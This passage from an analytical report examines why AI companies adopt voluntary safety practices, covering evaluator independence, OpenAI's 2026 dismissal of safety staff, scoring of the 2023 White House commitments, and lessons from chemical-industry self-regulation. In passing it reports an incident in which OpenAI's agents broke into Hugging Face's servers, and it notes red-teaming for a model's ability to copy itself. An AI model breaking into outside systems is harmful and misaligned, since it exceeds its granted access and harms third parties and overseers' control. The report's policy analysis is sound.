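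That is a good reason to tolerate some ties, but they can still do harm. Rules about donations cover money that has already changed hands, but do little about an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company next year or would lose friends by publishing a harsh report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first condition more clearly than the second because it relies on free access to companies' models.

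Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and is talking to other organisations. But evaluators from outside the effective altruist circle have conflicts of interest too. Accenture sells services built on Anthropic's models, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company.

The conduct of funded groups is some evidence that shared funding does not stop them from criticising AI companies. The Center for AI Safety received large grants from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, and it still organised the November 2026 statement against Anthropic. METR has been less confrontational, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

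If evaluators do treat companies they know more leniently, a company with ties to its evaluators would be more willing to adopt outside testing because it would expect fewer unwelcome findings. Those ties would also give outsiders less reason to rely on the results.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Contact with outside evaluators can also be risky for a company's staff. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Wang, Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI software company, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for that investigation.

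The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said the company told her the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting, and says the IT department failed to remove it when she asked.

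OpenAI denies punishing the three researchers for raising concerns. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each of the three had broken policy more than once and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. This suggests that the work with the evaluator was part of the complaint, although Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. METR declined to comment.

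OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. The two accounts are also more compatible than they seem. Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as it went along. Under those conditions, an employee could have acted in good faith and still have broken a rule, or the company's later interpretation of one.

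The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but that has not happened. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the agreements fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September.

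The effect on the remaining staff is harder to see. If they now say less to outside researchers, evaluators will lose a source of information that contracts cannot replace. Earlier arrangements relied heavily on goodwill. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early tests for OpenAI, Anthropic and others as informal pilots, without formal commitments on access. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI, among other things, to write down how its employees may work with outside safety organisations.

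## How well the four factors predict what companies adopt

Each of the four factors explains adoption in only some cases. To learn which factor best predicts adoption in general, researchers need a list of practices that many companies faced at the same time. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 are the closest thing to such a list, and Wang and colleagues have scored how fully each company kept them.

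### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments by AI companies. The companies promised to have staff and outside experts try to make their models do harm (red-teaming). They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. The remaining commitments were to mark AI-made images and audio, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

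Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Outside testing, rewards for reporting flaws, provenance labels and model documentation all existed as proposals before the White House took them up. It also took up items that reflected the government's own worries. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that senior officials had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models, and that the government had already briefed the companies on cybersecurity.

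The promises about particular models were narrower than they sounded. In July they covered only models more powerful than any then released. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so a company that never released a stronger model owed little. It also added qualifiers, so red-teamers had to consider the listed dangers only where relevant to the model.

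Under both versions, the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered the same issues. The White House was preparing an executive order at the time, and its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". All eight commitments therefore came with some prospect of regulation.

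### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the commitments. They used only what the 16 companies had themselves published by December 31, 2024, and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analyses. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

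Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering yes-or-no questions often agree by luck. If each researcher gave a point about 53% of the time, they would agree on half the questions by chance, so they reached only about half of the possible agreement beyond that. A difference of one or two points between companies therefore means little.

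The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies 40.7%. Companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September 44.6%. Both groups had at least 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because the commitments suited its business better.

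Forum members score higher partly because membership itself earns points on two of the information-sharing indicators. Without those two, the gap narrows from 34 percentage points to about 30.

The researchers also gave full marks where a practice did not apply. Eight of the 16 companies made no image or audio models, so they received all four points for marking AI-made media. Without points awarded this way, the overall average falls from 53% to about 49%.

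A default score also explains why Wang and colleagues give two averages for protecting model weights. As far as they knew, Palantir did not develop frontier models. The average is 17% if Palantir gets no points on this commitment and 22.9% if it gets all three points by default. Among the other 15 companies, the average is about 18%.

### Nine practices compared

The table rates nine of the practices on four factors, then gives their uptake. Cost is how much adopting the practice would immediately hurt a company's competitive position. Visibility is how easily outsiders can tell whether a company has adopted it, and regulatory use is how much adopting it would help the company with legislators and officials. Ties means that signatories had staff among the people who developed the practice, or formal links to them. All the ratings are rough judgements made after the scores, so they may fit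 the results better than they should.

| Practice | Origin | Cost | Visibility | Regulatory use | Ties | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting capabilities | Companies, later model cards | Low | High | Medium | Some | 16 of 16 |
| Joining an information-sharing forum | Government request | Low | High | High | None | 16 of 16 |
| Marking AI-made images and audio | Outside practice | Low | High | High | Many | About 84% among the eight makers |
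| Red-teaming by outside experts | Outside practice | Medium | Medium | High | Some | 8 of 16 |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | Outside practice | Low | High | Medium | Some | 34.4% |
| Publishing tests for severe risks | Outside practice and government request | Medium | High | High | Some | 5 of 16 |
| Protecting model weights | Government request | High | Low | High | None | 17% or 22.9% |
| Sharing information with government | Government request | Medium | Low | High | Some | 2 of 16 |
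| Helping citizens understand AI | Government request | Low | High | Low | None | 0 of 16 |

Low-cost practices have an average uptake of 64%, compared with 28% for the rest. Highly visible practices average 58%, compared with 26% for the rest. Regulatory use makes almost no difference, as practices rated high on it average 49% and the others 45%.

These averages depend heavily on two practices that every company adopted. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models. All 16 also earned the point for joining a forum, because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the government had set up. Without these two practices, the gap for cost shrinks from 36 points to 12 and the gap for visibility from 32 to 11. With only seven practices left, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

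The same method does not work for ties, because a tie connects a particular company to a particular proposer. A fairer test compares companies within one practice. Six of the eight companies that made image or audio models sat on the steering committee of C2PA, the coalition behind the main provenance standard, and all six scored 100% for marking AI-made media. The two outside the coalition, Stability AI and Apple, scored 75% and 0%.

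This apparently strong support for the ties hypothesis is partly circular, because one of the four indicators is whether the company works with industry peers and standards bodies. OpenAI was also attaching C2PA labels to its images before it joined the committee, so in that case adoption came before the tie.

Sharing information with government gives a similar result. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, by agreeing to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Paul Christiano, who had ties to both companies, had joined the institute in 2024. If those ties mattered, they may have affected only the timing of the agreements, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached similar ones in 2026.

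### Practices that do not fit

Paying people to report flaws costs a frontier developer little, and anyone can see whether a company offers to do so, so the uptake of 34.4% is surprisingly low. The figure partly reflects how Wang and colleagues counted. The White House asked companies either to set up bounties, contests or prizes, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounties. The researchers treated these alternatives as two separate indicators, so a company that did exactly what it had promised could get half marks.

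If either alternative counts as adoption, uptake rises to 8 of 16 companies, including all six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Among the other ten, only Adobe and Inflection qualify. Leading developers therefore behaved much as the cost and reputation hypotheses predict, and most of the exceptions were companies that few safety campaigners were watching.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, reports that the bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta did not pay for jailbreaks or for getting a model to help with misuse. OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, yet Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, told Transformer that the commitment's wording was so vague that even a programme with large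 exclusions arguably complied.

Companies may exclude jailbreaks from their bug bounties because jailbreaks are harder to eliminate than ordinary software flaws. A company can usually patch an ordinary flaw and close the report, but if it pays for jailbreaks, it may keep receiving reports indefinitely, each of them evidence that its safeguards can fail. If so, a jailbreak bounty deserves a higher cost rating than an ordinary bug bounty, and companies have adopted the lower-cost version of the practice.

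Helping citizens understand AI is also cheap to start and easy to see, but no company earned the point for it. The scoring rule required a sustained programme that taught the public about the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund to improve AI literacy among voters and vulnerable communities, but got no credit because they had described it as promoting understanding of what AI can do. A more lenient rule would have given both companies the point.

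By contrast, eight companies earned the point for a related promise, to support the education and training of students and workers. This may be because training people to use AI could create customers, while teaching them about its limitations could reduce sales.

Most companies scored zero on protecting model weights, even though they have their own reasons to protect valuable property and officials were pressing them to do it. Meta, one of the companies that scored zero, lets the public download some of its most advanced models, so it has less to gain from guarding those weights. Several others did not develop frontier models. The companies that did may have had good security that they chose not to describe.

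### Why the comparison is weak evidence

The most serious problem is that the scores depend on what companies publish, which favours visible practices. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments asked companies to publish anything. Suppose 80% of companies adopt both a visible practice and a hidden one. If researchers find public evidence of the visible practice at 95% of those companies but of the hidden one at only 20%, the scores will be 76% and 16%. That 60-point gap is larger than the 32-point difference between highly visible practices and the rest.

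Secrecy is at least as much of a problem now as it was in 2024. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only the participating companies know the details of a voluntary government review of new models. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the government has renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Outsiders can see that the companies take part in these schemes, but not how much they share or whether the terms have become weaker.

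Asking the companies would not solve the problem. In late 2024 they said they were working to fulfil the commitments (Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*). Wang and colleagues checked several such accounts and disagreed with some of them. Meta, for instance, counted published documents about its models as sharing information with other companies. Salesforce claimed credit for a bounty programme without saying that it covered its AI systems.

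The scores also measure what companies were doing at the end of 2024, regardless of why they did it. OpenAI opened its bug bounty three months before it signed the commitments, and Adobe and Microsoft had helped found C2PA more than two years earlier. Some companies may have signed partly because they already did some of what the commitments described.

For the same reason, the list leaves out proposals that companies refused. Ee and O'Brien observe that the commitments do not specify how a company should decide whether to let the public download a model, or what effect bad test results should have on a release. Promises on those points could have been expensive. If companies generally reject costly proposals, most such proposals never reached the list, and the table understates how much cost matters.

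The data also contain far fewer than 480 independent observations. A company with a large policy staff will tend to score well on many indicators at once. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information, and the Forum publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. If one member adopts a practice because another did, counting both as separate evidence overstates the strength of the evidence.

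Finally, the factors occur together. Every low-cost practice in the table is also highly visible, so nobody can tell whether companies adopted these practices because they were cheap or because people could see them. Expected regulation is even harder to test, because the White House backed all nine practices while promising to regulate. The lack of any pattern in the regulatory ratings is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis that expected regulation drives adoption. Expected regulation could matter a great deal in getting companies to sign the whole list without explaining why they did more about some items than others.

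### Other explanations

Commercial benefit explains some of the results at least as well as the four factors do. All 16 companies reported capabilities, but only five published severe-risk tests. Companies can publish capability and severe-risk test results in the same document, where outsiders can see both equally well, so this comparison holds visibility nearly constant and is more informative than the averages above. Wan and colleagues found the same pattern in their transparency index and linked it to sales and the fear of lawsuits.

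The evidence still cannot separate the benefit of one disclosure from the cost of the other. Some companies may also have had nothing to publish, because they had never run the tests. Nvidia, for example, published safety results but got no credit because it reported none for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Clear instructions may matter too. Companies could follow the C2PA standard to mark their images, but they had only a line or two of guidance on helping citizens understand AI. Wang and colleagues found several commitments so vaguely worded that they questioned whether such promises mean much. Vagueness cannot explain everything, however. To protect model weights, companies made the fairly specific promise to limit access to people whose jobs required it and set up a programme to detect insider threats, but only Anthropic provided public evidence of such a programme.

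Company size may also explain the scores, since large companies have more staff to run programmes and write about them. Apple is evidence against this because it is one of the largest companies in the world and came last, although it is unusually secretive and had only five months between signing and the cut-off. Anthropic is also evidence against it, since it is much smaller and scored 80%.

Sincere concern about AI could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic scored well. They were the only companies whose red-teaming covered every danger on the White House list, including a model's ability to copy itself. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-copying, according to Transformer, although Meta said it tested for related cyber abilities. But OpenAI and Anthropic also have close ties to safety researchers, attract a lot of attention from campaigners and expect regulators to focus on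 them, so all four hypotheses predict their high scores.

Testing for a danger also does not show that a company acts on the result. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI squeezed the tests of its GPT-4o model into one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A yes-or-no indicator scores a hurried test the same as a careful one.

Low cost and commercial benefit together explain more of the table than any other pair of explanations. They fit the findings that every company reports capabilities, that risk results are scarce, that the bounty programmes have exclusions, and that companies prefer training to public understanding. But the table covers only nine practices, and someone with a different theory could have rated several of them differently.

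### A study that could separate the factors

A better study would start with proposals rather than commitments. Researchers could collect every specific safety practice that nonprofits, academics and industry groups recommended to AI companies over, say, five years, including those that no company adopted. Engineers could then estimate each practice's cost, and policy staff could estimate its regulatory use, without knowing which practices companies had adopted. Grant and employment records would show which companies had ties to each proposer.

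The researchers would next record, for each company and practice, the quarter in which the company adopted it, if it ever did. A standard model for this kind of data is

h = h0 × exp(b1 × cost + b2 × visibility + b3 × regulation + b4 × ties)

h is the rate at which companies that have not yet adopted a practice do so in a given quarter, and h0 is that rate when all four factors are zero. Each b measures the effect of one factor when the others stay the same. If ties is 1 for a company connected to the proposer and 0 otherwise, b4 = 0.47 would mean that a connected company adopts about 1.6 times as fast as an unconnected one, which is roughly the effect of one shared director in the poison-pill research.

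The model can separate the factors' effects only if the factors vary independently. The sample would therefore need some practices that are cheap but hidden, perhaps limiting which employees can read users' conversations, and others that are expensive but visible, perhaps delaying a launch for outside tests. Researchers would need confidential access to observe the hidden practices. If the companies agreed, the auditors they are to hire under the 2026 White House Accord could answer yes-or-no questions about these practices without revealing security details.

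Studying changes over time would test the four factors better than enlarging the sample. Anthropic made its weapons filters much cheaper to run while their visibility hardly changed, so if cost matters, rivals should have adopted similar filters faster afterwards. Governor Newsom's veto of California's SB 1047 made some legal duties less likely but not others, so researchers could compare practices the bill would have required with similar ones it left out. If expected regulation matters, adoption of the practices in the bill should have slowed relative to the others after the veto.

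An experiment could directly test the effect of reputation. An organisation that grades AI companies could choose 40 practices, announce a random half of them as next year's public criteria, and track the other half in secret. With nine companies, this would give 360 company-practice pairs. If companies adopted more of the announced practices than the secret ones, publicity would be the likely cause, because a random choice should not favour cheap practices or well-connected proposers. The organisation would have to keep the other 20 secret for a year, and companies that adopted a few related practices together would make the comparison less clear.

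Researchers could start a smaller test immediately, using the Accord. All of its signatories except xAI also made the 2023 commitments. Researchers could publish ratings of the Accord's four steps before the first deadline on December 31, 2026, and predict which steps companies will carry out fully and which only in name. Publishing first would prevent them from fitting their ratings to the results, but six companies and four steps would give only 24 observations, far too few to settle the question.

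## When adoption for approval changes conduct: evidence from other industries

Companies in other industries have signed voluntary codes for decades, so researchers have had time to measure whether signatories behaved differently afterwards. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from US chemical plants, which are legally required to report their toxic emissions.

### Why organisations adopt policies they do not follow

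The theory of decoupling comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations set up departments, policies and procedures partly because the public, the law or a respected profession considers them proper. Sociologists had mostly assumed that the purpose was to coordinate work. An organisation with the expected policies looks responsible, so it can more easily attract money and support and answer claims of negligence, whether or not the policies do any good.

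Following an expected policy strictly often makes an organisation work less well, because general rules fit particular cases badly and take time to follow. But an organisation that refuses the policy loses approval. Meyer and Rowan observed that many organisations therefore keep the policy on paper and leave their staff to work as they think best. Managers can sustain this arrangement if they state goals vaguely, inspect little and avoid collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement.

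They expected less decoupling where outsiders can judge the product. A customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to tell whether a school has taught its students well. Programmers soon notice if an AI model writes bad code, but they cannot tell how well its developer protects it from theft. On this theory, AI companies' conduct should be more likely to depart from their safety policies than from their promises about product quality.

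Organisations that seek approval from the same audiences also tend to become more similar. DiMaggio and Powell's *The iron cage revisited* (1983) describes three processes behind this. In the coercive process, governments and others with power over an organisation press it to conform. In the mimetic process, an organisation that is unsure what works copies others. In the normative process, professionals bring the same training and standards to every organisation that hires them.

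All three processes could make AI companies' safety frameworks similar. Two US states require frameworks, nobody knows how best to manage models far more capable than today's, and safety researchers move between companies. The frameworks' similarity is therefore weak evidence that each company examined the design and concluded that it works.

A company's conduct can differ from its policy without bad faith. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. It found that companies under identical pressure decoupled policy from conduct in different ways and for different reasons. Managers tended to do this deliberately when they knew much more than outsiders about what the company was doing. Where outsiders made conflicting demands, a gap could open without anyone planning it, because managers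 in different parts of the company understood the situation differently.

Frontier developers face both conditions. Outsiders see little of their security or internal testing, and customers' demand for fewer refusals conflicts with campaigners' demand for stronger safeguards. If a company failed to follow its framework, outsiders would need internal evidence to tell whether executives had meant to mislead them.

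### Carrying out a policy that does not work

In the cases Meyer and Rowan emphasise, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish this kind of decoupling from means-ends decoupling, in which the organisation carries out the policy but the policy does little for its stated purpose. They expect the second kind to become more common as demands for accountability make it harder for organisations to ignore their own policies.

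Suppose a safety framework requires a company to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor can discover skipped tests by asking for the results. But if the company runs every test with questions nothing like those a real attacker would ask, the auditor will find complete records, even though the tests have made the public no safer. This can happen even when everyone involved works conscientiously.

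Means-ends decoupling is especially hard to detect when the harm is rare. As an invented example, suppose that six companies each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, and that a new practice might halve that chance. The probability of ten years without a disaster would be 74% if the practice works and 55% if it does nothing, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence that the practice works.

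People who study chemical plants are better off, because they can count emissions and accidents at thousands of sites.

### Responsible Care and pollution

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created its Responsible Care programme in October 1989, when the industry badly needed approval. A disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Except near the plants, people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the conduct of careless companies hurt careful ones too. Jennifer Nash, who has compared such programmes, finds that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that citizens and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

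The association required all its members to adopt more than 100 management practices. These specified what a company had to do but not what it had to achieve. The code on pollution, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. A company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress in an annual report signed by the chief executive. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel persistent violators, but ten years later it had expelled nobody.

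AI safety frameworks are much like this design, since each company decides which capabilities are dangerous and which safeguards are sufficient. They tend to be more specific, though, about what should happen when a model reaches a threshold.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members using emissions reports from 3,606 plants. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and subtracted the prediction from the actual figure. A plant with a positive result was dirtier than comparable plants that year.

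Larger and better-known companies were more likely to belong to the programme, as one would expect if they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. So were companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry, a pattern economists call adverse selection. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats adverse selection as one of the main challenges for voluntary programmes, along with members that join and then make no effort.

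King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme made its members improve faster. In some of their analyses, members improved more slowly than non-members. In others, which compared each company or plant with itself over time, membership made no statistically significant difference. These comparisons are a weak test because they can detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

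The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. Its rate of improvement rose after the programme began, but the increase came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, a voluntary code could do some good even when its members treat it as a formality. They also warn that members may have reported emissions more carefully than non-members did, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison.

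### Responsible Care and accidents

Two later papers by the same pair of economists reached opposite conclusions about the programme because one measured pollution and the other measured accidents. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, which could make the programme look worse than it was. To correct for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, predicted membership from facts that should not themselves affect a plant's pollution, such as whether its owner had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. They concluded that membership raised pollution.

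Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method and concluded that membership made accidents much less likely. The table compares their results with those of King and Lenox.

| Study | Sample | What it measured | Result for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Improvement in toxicity-weighted emissions | Slower than non-members, or no significant difference |
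| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Toxicity-weighted pollution | 15.9% higher than at comparable plants |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Accidents | 69.3% less likely, or a smaller reduction with another method |

The size of the effect on accidents is uncertain. The main estimate is a reduction of 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched members with non-members that had similar measured characteristics, the reduction was 0.66. The larger estimate depends on the assumption that pressure from pollution regulators led companies to join the programme but did not directly affect their accidents. That assumption may be wrong, since a manager worried about pollution inspectors might also take more care to prevent leaks and explosions. Even using the smaller estimate, the economists calculate that the programme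 avoided losses of $180 million a year.

The difference between pollution and accidents may come from who bears the harm. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its staff and makes the news, while routine emissions do a little harm to many people, who may never learn where it came from. A company that adopts a code for its own benefit has good reason to carry out the parts that prevent explosions and less reason to spend money on the rest.

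AI companies worry about disasters more than about routine emissions, so the accident result is the more encouraging precedent for them. A company whose model caused a catastrophe would itself suffer badly. But the figures for chemical plants imply about four accidents a year per 100 plants without the programme, which gave managers many chances to learn what goes wrong. A frontier developer may have no such experience before its first severe accident. It also cannot lose more than its own value, however many people it harms.

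The programme seems to have given the industry some of the protection it wanted. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. If accidents really became rarer, that justified some of the renewed confidence, but what members did about pollution did not.

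### Do early adopters mean it more?

Hospitals provide evidence that the timing of adoption matters. Total quality management, a set of methods for finding and removing the causes of errors and waste, became fashionable in American hospitals. *Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) combined surveys with records from more than 2,700 hospitals. Early adopters adapted the methods to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to take up the standard version and gained legitimacy from it.

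A hospital that adopts a method before there is pressure to do so probably has a problem to solve. Once the method is normal, a hospital may adopt it to avoid seeming outdated. But comparing early and late adopters does not show that adopting early makes an organisation sincere, because well-run hospitals may be quicker to try new ideas.

Responsible Care is a warning against relying on early adoption. Of the companies King and Lenox studied, about 130 were members in 1990 and only 160 in 1996, so the discouraging results mostly concern the founding members. King and Lenox also found little difference between the founders and companies that joined later. The founders joined the programme early, but they were already responding to public distrust.

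The effect of a practice on a company's conduct may therefore depend on whether the company adopts it before or after outsiders start demanding it. Anthropic published its safety framework before governments had asked for one, while Meta published its own after promising governments that it would. If AI companies follow the pattern found in hospitals, Anthropic's framework should have influenced its conduct more than Meta's influenced Meta's. But a dozen AI companies provide less reliable evidence of such a pattern than thousands of hospitals do. Early adopters in AI also had less to guide them. A hospital could try a method, measure waiting times or errors and adjust, whereas Anthropic was writing safeguards for models that did not yet exist. Later adopters could copy a version that others had already corrected.

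### Inspection with and without threats

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which of those that committed to regulating themselves followed through. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records of obeying the law were less likely to follow through.

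One explanation for why surveillance helped while threats did not is that threats change which facilities promise to regulate themselves. A facility that expects a penalty may make that promise just to avoid the penalty, whereas one that volunteers probably intends to act on it. Regular inspection then makes it harder for either to let the work lapse. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on an organisation's sense of obligation but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

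If AI companies behave the same way, their promises deserve the least trust when they are trying to forestall a particular law, and little trust when they have often broken earlier promises. But inspectors under the Clean Air Act enforce legal limits that existed before any facility volunteered to do more. Most US states have no comparable limits for frontier AI, and where a law requires a safety framework, the company writes its own.

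Customers can do some of the inspecting. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) studied companies in China that were certified under international management standards and found that they differed in how far they complied. Compliance depended on what customers wanted, how closely customers monitored the companies, whether the companies expected customers to punish violations, and what the companies were capable of.

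A bank that buys an AI model could likewise ask for evidence that the developer follows its own safety framework, and could buy from another developer if it refused. This pressure would work best at preventing failures that hurt the bank, such as leaks of its data, and would do little to reduce dangers to people who are not customers.

### What sanctions need in order to work

An association's threat to expel violators matters only if it can catch them and if they would mind leaving. Suppose a member saves c by cutting corners, inspectors catch it with probability d, and expulsion would cost it L. A member that looks only to its own interests complies if

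d × L > c

With invented values of c = 10 and d = 0.2, expulsion has to cost the member more than 50. If better inspection raises d to 0.8, it has to cost only more than 12.5. If nobody inspects, d is 0 and no threat works.

The chemical association's threat to expel members was weak for two reasons. Members assessed themselves, which kept the chance of detection (d) low, and a company that had never seen an expulsion had little reason to fear one. King and Lenox add that competition law often limits how far an industry's members can punish each other.

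AI companies would find expulsion even harder to use. An association of half a dozen developers would lose much of its authority by expelling one of them, and the expelled company could keep selling its models. The threat would be stronger if membership brought something developers needed, such as insurance or the right to bid for government contracts.

The nuclear industry had a stronger arrangement. US nuclear operators set standards for themselves and assess each other's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", because operators knew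 it could act if they ignored INPO.

Of these cases, nuclear power is the closest to frontier AI in the kind of risk it carries. A few companies run the plants, severe accidents are rare, and one company's accident can turn the public against all of them. But regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so a company could spend more on safety without fear of losing its market to a less careful rival. Frontier developers compete fiercely, and no regulator has the commission's established power to shut them down, although the US government has improvised with export controls.

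In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King lists what effective programmes have in common. They discipline members using outside pressure, either from campaigning groups or from the threat of government regulation. They check compliance impartially, often through third parties, and they have a way to revise their rules. King's emphasis on the threat of regulation is compatible with Short and Toffel's findings if members face that threat when they break their promises but did not sign because of it.

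### How a symbolic programme can become real

Staff can sometimes put substance into a policy that executives adopted for show. Meyer and Rowan argued that even in decoupled organisations, people who publicly commit themselves to a policy also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage". An AI company might hire a safety team mainly to reassure the public. But if the team believes in its job, it will build tests, find faults and object when colleagues want to ignore those faults, and the company may come to depend on its work.

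This kind of commitment is fragile because the team's influence lasts only while its members stay and executives listen to them. The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026 gave other safety staff a reason to be cautious. Meyer and Rowan also point out that informal work behind the scenes spares an organisation public embarrassment. Dedicated staff who quietly make up for a weak policy may therefore hide its weakness from the people who could demand a better one.

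Outsiders can also hold organisations to their commitments, as happened with Responsible Care. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's public reply to the research, which said that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme was mandatory and included third-party verification. In 2005 the programme began to require independent certification of every participant, according to the economics paper *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King says a federal report found that his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme. He is describing his own influence, but the reforms did address the weakness the two had identified.

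King and Lenox could check the industry's promises only because of the mandatory emissions reports. They say a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. To repeat it for AI, researchers would need comparable figures from every developer, including those that had promised nothing, but companies now choose most of what they disclose.

They would also have less time. Independent certification became compulsory in Responsible Care about 16 years after the programme began, whereas Anthropic's leaders thought in early 2026 that the company might need its strictest safeguards within two years.

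## Safety frameworks from 2023 to 2026: what was kept and what was dropped

Anthropic has revised its safety framework eight times since September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) logs every revision, so readers can compare the company's original promises with its current ones. OpenAI's framework has faced a harder test, because in September 2026 the company announced that one of its models had reached the framework's highest danger level.

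### The five components METR proposed

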